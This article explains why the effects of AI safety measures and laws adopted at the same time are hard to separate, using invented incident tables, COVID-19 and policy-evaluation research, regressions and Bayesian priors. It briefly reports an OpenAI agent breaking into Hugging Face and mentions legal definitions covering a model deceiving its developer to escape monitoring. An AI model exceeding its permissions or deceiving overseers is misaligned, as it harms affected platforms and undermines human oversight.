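# Separating the effects of AI safety measures adopted at the same time

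## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

AI companies and the governments that regulate them often adopt several safety policies within a few months. Working out how much each policy reduced the harm from AI systems is a problem of causal attribution, which researchers in medicine, economics and public health have often faced. For example, a new drug, a new hospital routine and a mild winter can all precede a fall in deaths, and death records do not show which of them caused it.

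A simple invented example shows most of the difficulty. A developer releases a new model in August and adds three safety measures with it: a filter that blocks dangerous requests, an identity check for users who want access to sensitive functions, and a monitor that looks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) exceeding their permissions. A law on AI safety takes effect in the same quarter. A public database records 40 incidents (events in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does) with the developer's products in the quarter before the release and 28 in the quarter after. The question is how much each change, such as the filter or the law, affected the number of incidents.

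A fall of 12 could have several explanations. The filter may account for all of it. The measures may have done nothing, and incidents may have fallen because customers left for a competitor and there were fewer conversations. Journalists may have lost interest and stopped reporting incidents. The new model is more capable, so it might have caused 60 incidents without the measures, in which case they prevented 32. A rise in the count would not prove that the measures failed either, because a law requiring companies to report incidents can raise the number on record while the true number falls.

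Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was a similar case. The company added safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested. Within three months of the release, new European duties began to apply to the company.

### Measures that overlapped in 2025 and 2026

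A frontier safety framework is a document in which a company names the capabilities that would make one of its most advanced ("frontier") models dangerous, and the safeguards it would then add. Major developers had such frameworks before California's law SB 53 required large developers to write, publish and comply with one. The legislature acknowledges this in its findings, which appear in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the dates.

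The European Union's AI Act also applied to the same companies. It places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and adds further duties for the most advanced models. A voluntary code helps companies show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains that the duties start a year or more before the power to enforce them.

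New York followed with the RAISE Act, which also requires large developers to publish safety protocols. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the act's passage. The New York State Senate's official statute page, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives its effective date.

| Measure | Dates | Whom it covers | Source |
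|---|---|---|---|
| Company frontier safety frameworks | Voluntary practice before September 2025; Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 | Developers that publish one | AGORA; Bommasani and colleagues |
| EU Code of Practice | Published 10 July 2025 | Companies that sign | European Commission |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Apply from 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 for new models and 2 August 2027 for existing ones | All providers, with extra duties for the most advanced models | European Commission |
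| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025; in effect 1 January 2026 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations, with fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Davis Wright Tremaine; AGORA |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026; in effect 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, with fuller duties above the same revenue | *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*; New York State Senate |

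Each law has at least two dates on which it could have begun to change behaviour, because companies prepare for a law once they know it is coming. New York's law has no legal force before 2027, yet it may already have influenced what developers did in 2026. Every day between May 2025 and January 2027 is within eleven weeks of a date in the table, so almost any turn in the incident count would fall near a date that supporters of one of the measures could cite.

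OpenAI and Anthropic fall under all five. Both signed the whole Code, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists both among the companies that must register in New York by 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York's revenue threshold is identical to California's, so a company that meets one meets both. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also signed the Code and have revenue far above the threshold. SB 53 applies to each of them if it has trained a model above the computing threshold.

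There are few exceptions. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign at all, citing legal uncertainties, according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Neither decision exempts the company from the Act itself, so comparing Meta with Google could at most isolate the effect of the Code, and would have to account for every other difference between the two companies.

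Several changes can happen at almost the same time. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, and separate rules began to require chatbots to tell users that they are dealing with AI, as the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) records. Days earlier, an OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. An association of small technology firms called this "an uncomfortable coincidence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. If such break-ins become rarer in 2027, Brussels could credit its enforcement, while the companies could credit the precautions that any firm takes after a public embarrassment. The dates alone would support both explanations.

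### The basic ideas

To claim that a measure worked is to compare what happened with the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to the same developer or place without the measure and which nobody can observe. If a person takes a tablet for a headache and feels better an hour later, the counterfactual is how the person would have felt at that hour without the tablet. The headache might have passed anyway. In the invented case, the earlier count of 40 is only an estimate of the counterfactual, and a poor one if the new model had more users or greater capabilities than the old one.

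A *bundle* is a set of measures that someone adopts at about the same time. The *bundle effect* is how much the whole set changes the outcome, compared with adopting none of it. Suppose a house costs €2,000 a year to heat. New windows reduce the heat it needs by a fifth, and a new boiler burns a quarter less fuel for the same heat. Together they cut the bill to €1,200, so the bundle effect is a saving of €800 a year.

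The *separate effect* of a measure is the change it causes, given a stated set of other measures already in place. The boiler saves €500 a year in the draughty house but only €400 once the new windows are in, because the house then needs less heat. Both figures are correct, so "the effect of the boiler" has no single value until someone specifies the windows. The effect of SB 53 likewise depends on what a company already does. Requiring companies to publish and follow a framework could change a great deal at a company without one, but may change little at a company that already does both, beyond making the framework harder to abandon.

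A *confounder* influences both whether a measure is adopted and the outcome, which distorts comparisons between cases with and without the measure. For example, households on streets with many burglaries buy more alarms and also suffer more burglaries, so a survey could find more break-ins at homes with alarms even if every alarm deters thieves. In AI, a model's capability can be a confounder. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because of what the model might be able to do, so comparing heavily guarded models with lightly guarded ones would partly mean comparing more dangerous models with less dangerous ones.

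*Collinearity* means that the same places adopt the same measures at the same times, which leaves little independent variation. A gardener who always waters and fertilises the tomatoes on the same evenings can learn that the routine works, but not which part of it matters. Watering without fertilising on a few evenings would help, but the conclusion would depend on those few evenings, and one unusually hot night could change it.

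An effect is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it, under stated assumptions. For example, suppose a café's receipts show only totals, and its customers always buy equal numbers of coffees and buns. One of each costs €5, and two of each cost €10. Even a million such receipts would reveal only the sum of the two prices, so a coffee could cost €1 or €4. A single receipt for one coffee would determine both prices, assuming they do not change from day to day. A regulator who merely has too little data can wait for more, but one whose data cannot identify the effect must gather another kind of data or defend an additional assumption.

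### Why compare AI with COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic produced the largest recent body of work on this problem. In the spring of 2020, governments across the world adopted non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs), measures against an epidemic other than drugs and vaccines, such as closing schools, banning large gatherings and ordering people to stay at home. Many governments adopted several within a couple of weeks. Researchers then tried to rank the measures by their effect on the reproduction number, R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. They could compare more than a hundred governments, which adopted the measures in different orders and with different strictness, using the counts of cases and deaths that many health agencies published daily.

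Researchers have much less to compare in AI. Twenty-one companies appear as full signatories of the EU Code, and the European Commission describes the Code's safety chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers. Comparing countries also helps less. A school closure in Denmark mainly affected infections in Denmark, so researchers could compare Denmark with other countries. But a developer that installs a filter will often install it for customers everywhere. A law in California can therefore change the product that people use in Kenya, and researchers then can't use Kenya to see what happens without the law.

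AI models also change faster than the coronavirus did. The variants that most altered the virus's spread arrived months apart, and laboratories could distinguish them by sequencing. Anthropic published its safety documentation for Claude 3.7 in late February 2025 and for Claude Opus 4 in May. A new release can change a model's abilities, users and safeguards on the same day.

No one publishes an agreed daily count of the harm that AI does. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the official definitions of an incident. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" is based mainly on harm that has already occurred. California's "critical safety incident", which New York copied, also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, before any harm results. The paper lists as an open question whether one failure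 that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many. Epidemiologists disputed which deaths to attribute to the virus, but each death counted only once.

AI safeguards are far easier to test by random assignment than school closures, because a developer can switch a safeguard on for some users of its own product and off for others.

### Who needs the answer, and how much evidence to demand

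Regulators need to know which rules to keep. From January 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review recent evidence every year and recommend whether to update the law's central definitions. In Brussels, the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so spending time on one duty leaves less for the others. Other legislatures are copying the package. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as another state with a law of this type. A state that copies the whole package only needs to know which parts work when it wants to remove one.

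Developers face the same choice over their own safeguards. A filter turns away some legitimate customers, and a monitor uses computing power and staff time. In the invented case, a company that wants to drop the identity check needs to know how many incidents that check prevents while the filter and monitor are still running. It cannot work this out from the 32 incidents that the bundle prevented. California law also requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days.

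People disagree about how much evidence lawmakers should have before they adopt a rule, and some want the standard to be high. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he said that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. Members of Congress who opposed the bill wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before lawmakers pursue "highly committal" policy.

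There are good reasons for this position. Rules cost money, and lawmakers seldom repeal them. Medicine requires trials because many plausible treatments turn out not to work, and the same caution applies to a rule that merely sounds sensible. An international panel of experts, quoted by Bommasani and colleagues, described an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting may leave society unprepared.

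Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that setting too high a bar for evidence delays action and also keeps the evidence from appearing. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study the harms that are easy to measure, and industry pays for much of the research. They note that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years. Their argument depends on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems (as a ban on an ingredient does in the food industry), and process rules, which limit how they go about it (as nutrition labeling does). They accept that limited understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, since registration, risk assessments and incident reports supply the missing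 knowledge. They list 15 regulatory goals of this kind.

The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Five of the seventeen researchers, including Rishi Bommasani and Fei-Fei Li, also worked on the California report, which recommends policies that generate evidence. Casper and colleagues note that the seventeen called for incident reporting, though without giving regulators a particular role in it. The remaining dispute is mostly about how burdensome process rules would be. Casper and colleagues argue that the risk of some unnecessary paperwork is practically negligible, but they don't measure it, and someone who expects process rules to grow into heavier ones will give that risk more weight.

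Much of this debate concerns evidence that a danger exists, but neither position guarantees evidence that a rule reduces it. Nobody can observe a rule's effect on real-world incidents until somebody adopts the rule, so a strict demand for prior proof can block the only test. Process rules do not automatically provide that test either. If every large developer takes on the same reporting duty on the same day, the records improve for all of them at once, and there is no developer without the duty to compare them with. A legislature that wants to learn from its rules therefore has to consider when each one starts and for whom, as well as what it requires.

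## Theory: why measures adopted together are hard to separate

Suppose that a developer could observe its product under every combination of two measures, a filter and an identity check like those in the earlier example. Suppose also that its records contain every incident and cover so many sessions that chance does not affect the incident rates. This invented table gives the incidents per 100,000 sessions.

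| | No identity check | Identity check |
|---|---|---|
| **No filter** | 40 | 30 |
| **Filter** | 28 | 24 |

Together the measures prevent 16 incidents. As with the boiler and the new windows, the filter's effect depends on what is already in place, even with perfect data. If the developer adds the filter first, incidents fall from 40 to 28, a reduction of 12. If the identity check is already running, the filter reduces them from 30 to 24, a reduction of 6. The check prevents 10 incidents if it comes first and 4 if it comes second. The measures overlap because the identity check stops some of the people whose requests the filter would block.

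The numbers of incidents each measure prevents when it comes first add up to 22, more than the 16 they prevent together, and the numbers for coming second add up to only 10. Averaging over both orders credits the filter with 9 incidents and the check with 7, which add up to 16. Economists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide joint profits or costs among partners. It is a reasonable way to share credit but a poor guide to decisions, because a developer that drops the filter and keeps the check will have 6 more incidents, not 9.

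Stating effects as percentages sometimes keeps them from depending on the order of the measures. If the filter always stopped 30% of the remaining incidents and the check always stopped 25%, those percentages would hold in either order, and the two together would leave 21 incidents. In the table they leave 24, and the filter stops 30% of incidents on its own but only 20% of those that remain after the check.

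*Evaluating Interactions of Forest Conservation Policies on Avoided Deforestation* (Robalino, Sandoval and colleagues, 2015) estimates a table of this kind from real data. Costa Rica protects some forests as national parks and pays some landowners to keep their trees. A little private land inside the parks receives the payments too. The researchers compared forested plots with similar slope, rainfall, distance to roads and other features. Between 2000 and 2005, parks alone reduced the share of plots that lost their forest by 0.90 to 1.23 percentage points, depending on the matching method. Payments alone reduced it by 1.15 to 1.61 points. The two together reduced it by only 0.91 to 1.25 points, so the second measure seems to have added almost nothing. Robalino and colleagues suggest that Costa Rica enforces both measures well enough for either to suffice. But only 53 plots had both, and the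 difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects was not statistically significant.

Measures can also strengthen each other. Where enforcement is weak, a payment may allow a poor landowner to obey park rules that he would otherwise break. An AI monitor that flags suspicious accounts may achieve little until an identity check stops the people behind them from opening new ones.

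### What joint adoption hides

In Costa Rica, plots with both measures were scarce. For AI safeguards, the scarce cases are often those with one measure alone. A developer that introduces the filter and the check on the same day observes the 40 and the 24, but never the 28 or the 30. Many different accounts of the two measures fit what it has seen:

| What might be true | Neither | Filter only | Check only | Both |
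|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original table | 40 | 28 | 30 | 24 |
| Only the filter works | 40 | 24 | 40 | 24 |
| Only the check works | 40 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| They work only as a pair | 40 | 40 | 40 | 24 |
| The filter backfires | 40 | 44 | 20 | 24 |

The first and last columns are the same in every row, so only the total of 16 is identifiable. More sessions would measure the 40 and the 24 more precisely, but would not help determine which row is correct.

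A regression meets the same obstacle. The usual equation is

incidents = *a* + *b*₁ × filter + *b*₂ × check + error,

where "filter" and "check" are columns of ones and zeros that record whether each measure was in place. If every developer adopts both or neither, the two columns are identical, and the equation reduces to

incidents = *a* + (*b*₁ + *b*₂) × filter + error.

The data determine the sum, −16, but any pair of numbers with that sum fits equally well, such as −12 and −4, 0 and −16, or +10 and −26. Allowing for overlap between the measures does not help, because the analyst would do so by adding a third column, the product of the first two, which is also identical to them. Statistical software often drops the duplicate columns and prints −16 beside the remaining measure, and a careless reader may mistake that for the measure's own effect.

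One way to separate the effects of measures adopted together is to record how strict each measure is. Askitas, Tatsiramos and Verheyden (2021), in *Estimating worldwide effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 incidence and population mobility*, did this for eight policies in 175 countries. They explain that a policy's effect cannot be separated from the effects of other policies that were already in force throughout the days under study. If the others began during those days, the effects can be separated, but only imprecisely. They therefore scored each policy from 1 to 6, according to how binding it was and whether it covered the whole country, so two countries that closed schools and banned public events on the same day could still have different scores.

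Using this extra variation requires more assumptions. The model treats every one-point step on the scale as having the same effect, so turning a recommendation into a partial order counts the same as turning a partial order into a full one. The method also requires that governments did not choose stricter versions because their outbreaks were worse. To make that more plausible, Askitas and colleagues kept only countries that acted before their first 300 cases. AI developers also run their filters at different levels of strictness, so researchers could try the same approach if companies disclosed their settings.

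### When measures nearly always come together

Exact coincidence is the extreme case. More often, a few developers adopt one measure without the other, which makes the separate effects identifiable in principle. For example, a dataset might contain 100 developer-quarters, each covering one developer for three months. The developer has neither measure in 49 of them, both in 49, only the filter in one, and only the check in one.

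The *variance inflation factor* is the factor by which this overlap multiplies the variance of a measure's estimated effect. It equals 1/(1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of the variation in that measure that the other measures predict. If the measures vary independently, *R*² is 0 and the factor is 1. As *R*² approaches 1, the factor grows without limit. In the example, the correlation between the filter and the check is 0.96, so *R*² is about 0.92 and the factor is about 12.8. The 100 developer-quarters therefore contain as much information about the filter's separate effect as about eight would if developers had adopted the measures independently.

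The regression's arithmetic shows where the remaining information comes from. With these numbers of cases, the estimated effect of the filter is

½ × (average with both − average with neither) + ½ × (filter-only quarter − check-only quarter).

The 98 ordinary quarters determine the first half of the formula, which is the same for both measures. How the effect is split between the measures depends entirely on the other two quarters. With the exact rates from the original table, the formula gives −8 − 1 = −9 for the filter and −7 for the check, which match the averages over orders.

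Real counts vary by chance. If each quarter has 100,000 sessions and incidents occur independently, a count that averages 28 will typically differ from that average by about five. Suppose the one filter-only developer happens to record 38 incidents instead of 28. The filter is then estimated to prevent 4 incidents and the check 12, which reverses their ranking. If a trick for evading the filter spreads online and the count reaches 48, the filter will appear to cause incidents. The estimated total prevented is still 16 in both cases. A 95% confidence interval for the filter's effect would run from about 1 to 17 incidents prevented, but the interval for the bundle effect only from about 14 to 18.

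A developer that adopts only one of two measures that usually go together probably has a reason, as Meta did when it refused to sign the EU Code. An estimate that relies on that developer will also include the effects of anything else unusual about it.

### How much real policies overlap

Matthay, Hagan and colleagues (2021), in *The Revolution Will Be Hard to Evaluate*, measured how much social policies overlap, using 13 databases on subjects from tobacco to family leave. The databases record which cities, counties, states or countries had each policy and when. For each of 502 policies, the researchers calculated how well the other policies in the same database predicted its presence. For 65% of the policies, the others explained more than 90% of the variation.

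The researchers then simulated how this overlap affects estimates. They invented a health outcome on which the policy under study had no effect, and ran a regression that controlled for the other policies, the place and the date. They then removed the overlap by shuffling every policy at random among places and dates, and ran the regression again. They repeated this 1,000 times for each policy. The variance of the estimate was a median of 57 times as large with the real pattern of adoption as with the shuffled one. Margins of error grow with the square root of the variance, so they were about seven and a half times as wide. A study that could measure an effect to within 2 incidents without the overlap would measure it to within 15 with it.

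The overlap varied greatly by subject. It was highest for rules on recreational cannabis in American states, where the median correlation between two rules was 0.65 and four rules coincided perfectly. It was lowest for the rights of sexual minorities across countries, with a median correlation of 0.04. Policies that serve as alternatives overlapped less than policies that governments combine. For example, countries with child tax credits tended not to have child tax allowances. Researchers comparing two AI safeguards may likewise do better with a pair that developers treat as alternatives.

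Some of this overlap comes from how the databases define a policy. Rules on cannabis packaging exist only where cannabis is legal, so they begin together almost by definition. SB 53's duties to publish a safety framework and to comply with it would overlap perfectly for the same reason if a database listed them separately. The method also assumes that every policy in a database affects the outcome, and there would be less inflation in a study that needs to control for only a few of them. On the other hand, Matthay and colleagues looked at one subject and one level of government at a time. AI developers are subject to EU law, California law and their own frameworks at once, so a similar count for AI would have to combine several databases.

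Researchers who leave out the other policies get a biased estimate, but including them may make the estimate too imprecise to use. In the 100 developer-quarters, an analyst who ignores the identity check and compares quarters with and without the filter will estimate that the filter prevents 15.7 incidents. The result looks precise, but it credits the filter with almost all of the bundle's effect. A second analyst who studies the check and ignores the filter will estimate that the check prevents 15.6. Readers of both studies would conclude that the two measures together prevent about 31 incidents, when they prevent 16. Including both measures in the same analysis removes this double counting but makes the interval wide again. An analyst can narrow the interval with prior beliefs about each measure, though those beliefs may then determine most of the answer.

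### When one measure's estimate contains another's effect

Including the other measures in the regression can also introduce a bias that would remain even with unlimited data. An ordinary regression gives each measure a single coefficient, as if the measure worked equally well everywhere. If a measure's effect varies, some of that effect can end up in the coefficient of a different measure. *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2024) calls this *contamination bias*.

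In one example, two schools of equal size randomly assign pupils to a small class, a class with a teaching aide or an ordinary class. The first school puts 5% of its pupils in small classes and 45% in classes with an aide. The second puts 45% in each. Small classes have no effect on test scores in either school. Aides raise scores by one point in the second school and have no effect in the first. Yet a regression that includes both treatments and the school estimates the effect of small classes as −0.47 points.

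The false result arises because the regression assumes that an aide has the same effect in every school. It estimates that effect at about 0.29, which is far too low for the second school. A higher baseline for that school, about 0.53 points, partly offsets the error, although its pupils in ordinary classes score 0. Pupils in its small classes also score 0, so they appear to fall short of the baseline. Because nine in ten of all pupils in small classes attend this school, the shortfall appears to be an effect of small classes.

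The bias would vanish if aides worked equally well in both schools, or if each school assigned aides and small classes independently, so that some pupils had both. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also reanalysed nine published datasets and found meaningful contamination in two of the three observational studies, but no evidence of it in the six randomised experiments. In the experiment they examined most closely, the effects varied, but the chance of receiving each treatment differed too little between schools to cause meaningful contamination.

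Difference-in-differences studies, which compare the change over time among adopters with the change among non-adopters, have the same weakness. *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2020) shows how it arises with four groups. For example, four developers might begin with no measures. In the next quarter, the first adopts nothing, the second adopts the filter, the third adopts the check and the fourth adopts both. All four cells of the table now have data, so collinearity is no longer the problem.

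The regression estimates the filter's effect by averaging two comparisons, one between the second developer and the first and one between the fourth and the third. Suppose the filter prevents 12 incidents at every developer that installs it, while the check prevents 10 at the third developer but 20 at the fourth, which had more fraudulent accounts. The first comparison gives 12, which is correct. In the second, the measures prevent 32 incidents at the fourth developer and 10 at the third, a difference of 22. The average is 17, so the regression overstates the filter's effect by 5 incidents that the check prevented.

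In this simple case, adding a separate term for the combination of measures corrects the filter's estimate. However, the fourth developer's extra 10 incidents would then look like a benefit of combining the measures, when they only reflect its larger number of fraudulent accounts. With more periods, such a term can increase the contamination.

Effects that change over time cause similar errors. Suppose a developer adopts the identity check this quarter, and an analyst compares it with a competitor that has had the filter since last quarter. Users have learned to evade the filter, so it now prevents 4 incidents a quarter instead of 10. The competitor's incidents therefore rise by 6, and the comparison overstates the new check's effect by 6 incidents. This error is especially likely with AI safeguards because people keep looking for ways around them.

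De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille show that controlling for every other policy on record, a common response to confounding, can make the bias worse. They reanalysed American data on rules for daycare centres, including the years of schooling that states required of directors. When the regression included the other rules, each additional required year appeared to reduce the revenue of home-based daycare, a competing service, by $566,000. When it left them out, the estimated reduction was $20,000 and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Assuming the same limit on the size of every effect, the largest possible bias was almost five times as great in the regression with more controls. This compares worst cases, so it does not prove that the smaller figure is right.

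Their alternative is to use only clean comparisons. A developer that changes one measure while keeping its others fixed counts as a case, and is compared with developers that started with the same measures and changed none. This keeps the other measures' effects out of the estimate, provided that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. However, few cases qualify, and there may be none if most developers change several safeguards with each new model.

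### How combinations multiply

Each measure is either adopted or not, so every added measure doubles the number of possible combinations. Two measures have four combinations, and eight have 256. The effect of any one of the eight could differ with each of the 128 combinations of the other seven. Even if the 21 companies that signed the EU Code in full all used different combinations, they would cover at most 21 of the 256 at any one time. A factorial experiment can deliberately cover the missing combinations by assigning them at random, but ordinary adoption leaves most of them unobserved.

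Researchers usually reduce the problem by assuming that most interactions do not exist. If the eight effects add up, the analyst needs to estimate only a baseline and one effect for each measure, or nine numbers. Allowing every pair of measures to overlap or reinforce each other adds 28 more, for a total of 37. Including these interactions makes the model more realistic but requires more varied data. Omitting them gives more precise estimates, but these will be misleading if the measures do interact, as the filter and the check do.

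Researchers can sometimes separate the effects of measures adopted together by studying a narrower outcome. Matthay and colleagues cite research on the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit that low-paid American workers usually receive between February and April. States often change it together with other welfare benefits, but those benefits lack its seasonal pattern. The researchers therefore compared eligible and ineligible people in months with and without payments. A developer that introduced a filter for chat requests together with a monitor for AI agents could try something similar. A fall in incidents that involved only agents would suggest that the monitor was responsible, as long as nothing else had changed for agents alone.

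### When the bundle effect is the better question

If no such difference is available, Matthay and colleagues suggest studying the set of policies as a whole. In one example they give, researchers sorted American states into four groups by the overall strictness of their alcohol policies and found that the groups differed in how much people drank. Some COVID-19 researchers similarly grouped just two measures, school and university closures, which governments usually ordered together.

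The bundle effect is the right quantity to estimate when the decision concerns the whole bundle, as when a legislature considers copying SB 53, or when the measures cannot function apart. A duty to report incidents and an office that receives the reports are separate items in a budget, but estimating the effect of one without the other would make little sense.

Estimating the combined effect of a bundle of measures avoids collinearity among them, but the estimate can still be confounded by other changes, such as a more capable model released on the same day. The bundle must also mean the same thing in each case studied. Two companies may both have "a filter and an identity check" while one asks for a passport and the other for an email address. The average effect across the two companies would then not be the effect of either company's bundle.

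A company that wants to remove one costly safeguard can use the bundle effect to estimate only a range for how many incidents the removal would add. If neither measure ever increases incidents, the unobserved rates with the filter alone and with the check alone must each lie between 24 and 40 per 100,000 sessions, so removing either measure would add between 0 and 16. That range is too wide to justify keeping or dropping an expensive identity check. The range would be more useful if the bundle effect were small. For example, if incidents had fallen only from 40 to 39, removing either measure could add at most one incident per 100,000 sessions under the same assumption.

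## Theory: what prior beliefs can and cannot add

When data cannot separate the effects of two measures, an analyst can bring in what people already believe about each one. In Bayesian statistics, the analyst expresses these beliefs as a *prior*, a probability distribution for the unknown quantity before seeing the data, and combines it with the data to get a *posterior*, the updated distribution. Suppose a postal clerk guesses that a sealed parcel weighs about 2 kg, with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg. A scale whose errors have the same standard deviation shows 3 kg. The clerk's updated estimate is 2.5 kg, halfway between the two. If the scale's errors had a standard deviation of only 0.1 kg, the first guess would hardly matter, and the estimate would be 2.96 kg.

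Data often overwhelm a vague prior in this way, according to *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), draft guidance from the FDA, the American drug regulator. But the guidance warns that even a vague prior can strongly affect the estimate of a quantity about which the data contain little information. The division of credit between two measures adopted together is such a quantity.

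### Why more data do not settle the split

Let *a* be the effect of the filter and *b* the effect of the identity check, each measured as a change in the natural logarithm of the incident rate. Effects add on this scale if each measure stops a fixed share of the incidents that remain, which was only roughly true in the earlier four-cell table. Because the measures arrive together, the data depend only on the sum, *s* = *a* + *b*. The difference, *d* = *a* − *b*, describes how that total is split between the two measures.

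Suppose the priors for *a* and *b* are independent normal distributions with the same variance. Then

Cov(*s*, *d*) = Var(*a*) − Var(*b*) = 0.

Since *s* and *d* are jointly normal, zero covariance makes them independent, so the prior for the pair is p(*s*) × p(*d*). Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the probability of the data, which depends on *s* alone:

p(*s*, *d* | data) ∝ p(data | *s*) × p(*s*) × p(*d*).

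The first two factors on the right form the posterior for the sum. The third is the prior for the difference, which the data do not change. Ten times as much data would sharpen only the posterior for the sum.

Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, give the general result that once the identifiable quantity is fixed, data do not revise the prior for the remaining parameters. Gustafsson, Jaldén and colleagues (2020), in *Identifiability issues in estimating the impact of interventions on Covid-19 spread*, found a milder form of this problem in one influential model, whose data determined the sum of the measures' effects far better than any single effect.

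### One fall in incidents, three answers

Suppose incidents fall from 40 to 24 per 100,000 sessions when the filter and the check are introduced. The log change is −0.51, and we assume a standard error of 0.10, which corresponds to about 670,000 sessions in each period if incidents occur independently. The analyst gives each measure's effect on the log incident rate a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. This prior puts 95% of the probability on a *rate ratio* (the incident rate with a measure divided by the rate without it) between 0.38 and 2.66.

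The posterior mean for the filter is −0.25, a rate ratio of 0.78, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 1.57, so the filter might have prevented most incidents or caused many. With unlimited data showing the same fall, the interval would still run from 0.39 to 1.55.

A second analyst is confident that identity checks do very little and narrows the prior on their effect to a standard deviation of 0.1. The filter's estimate becomes −0.47, and its interval shrinks to between 0.48 and 0.81, which looks decisive. A third analyst holds the opposite view and swaps the two priors.

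| Prior standard deviations | Filter: rate ratio | Check: rate ratio | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 0.5, check 0.5 | 0.78 (0.39 to 1.57) | 0.78 (0.39 to 1.57) | 0.61 (0.50 to 0.74) |
| Filter 0.5, check 0.1 | 0.62 (0.48 to 0.81) | 0.98 (0.81 to 1.19) | 0.61 (0.50 to 0.74) |
| Filter 0.1, check 0.5 | 0.98 (0.81 to 1.19) | 0.62 (0.48 to 0.81) | 0.61 (0.50 to 0.74) |

All three analysts used the same data and agree about the bundle effect. When both priors have mean zero, the posterior mean for each measure is proportional to its prior variance. In the second row, the prior variance is 0.25 for the filter and 0.01 for the check, so the filter's posterior mean is 25 times the check's. The second and third analysts gave the observed fall the same probability in advance, so the fall cannot favour one analyst's priors over the other's.

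An even stronger assumption narrows the interval further. If an analyst assumes that the two effects are exactly equal and keeps the standard deviation of 0.5, the filter's interval runs from 0.70 to 0.86. Florens and Simoni use a prior of this kind, which confines two unknowns to a line, to show how a prior alone can identify a model. They call such identification artificial.

### Bounds from weaker assumptions

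An analyst who cannot defend a prior can report a range instead of a single estimate. Economists call this *partial identification*, meaning that the data and assumptions narrow the effect to a set of values. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends starting with the weakest and most credible assumptions, then seeing what stronger ones add.

Analysts can sometimes put bounds on a measure's effect with almost no assumptions. Suppose half of all developers have a filter, and in one year 20% of those with the filter and 40% of those without it have a serious incident. If every developer had the filter, the share with an incident would be between 10% and 60%, depending on what would have happened to the half that did not have it. If none had it, the share would be between 20% and 70%. The filter's effect is therefore between a reduction of 60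 percentage points and an increase of 40. Bounds of this kind always include zero, and *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, calls them often uninteresting in practice. They become more useful when the analyst adds assumptions about the direction of an effect.

For the fall from 40 to 24, ignoring sampling error for the moment, the ranges are:

| Assumption | Filter's rate ratio |
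|---|---|
| None | Any positive number |
| Neither measure raises incidents by more than 10% | 0.55 to 1.10 |
| Neither measure raises incidents | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| The same, and the check prevents at most a quarter of incidents | 0.60 to 0.80 |

The third row restates the earlier range of 0 to 16 incidents as a rate ratio. Case files could support the fourth row if they showed that only a quarter of the earlier incidents involved accounts that an identity check could have stopped. The filter must then account for the rest of the fall. Sampling error widens these ranges. The 95% confidence interval for the bundle's rate ratio is 0.49 to 0.73, which widens the last range to 0.49 to 0.97.

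Each added assumption narrows the range but gives critics more to dispute. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Even the assumption that safeguards never increase incidents can be wrong. If a filter rejects harmless requests, users may learn to disguise what they ask for, and an identity check creates a store of documents that thieves could steal.

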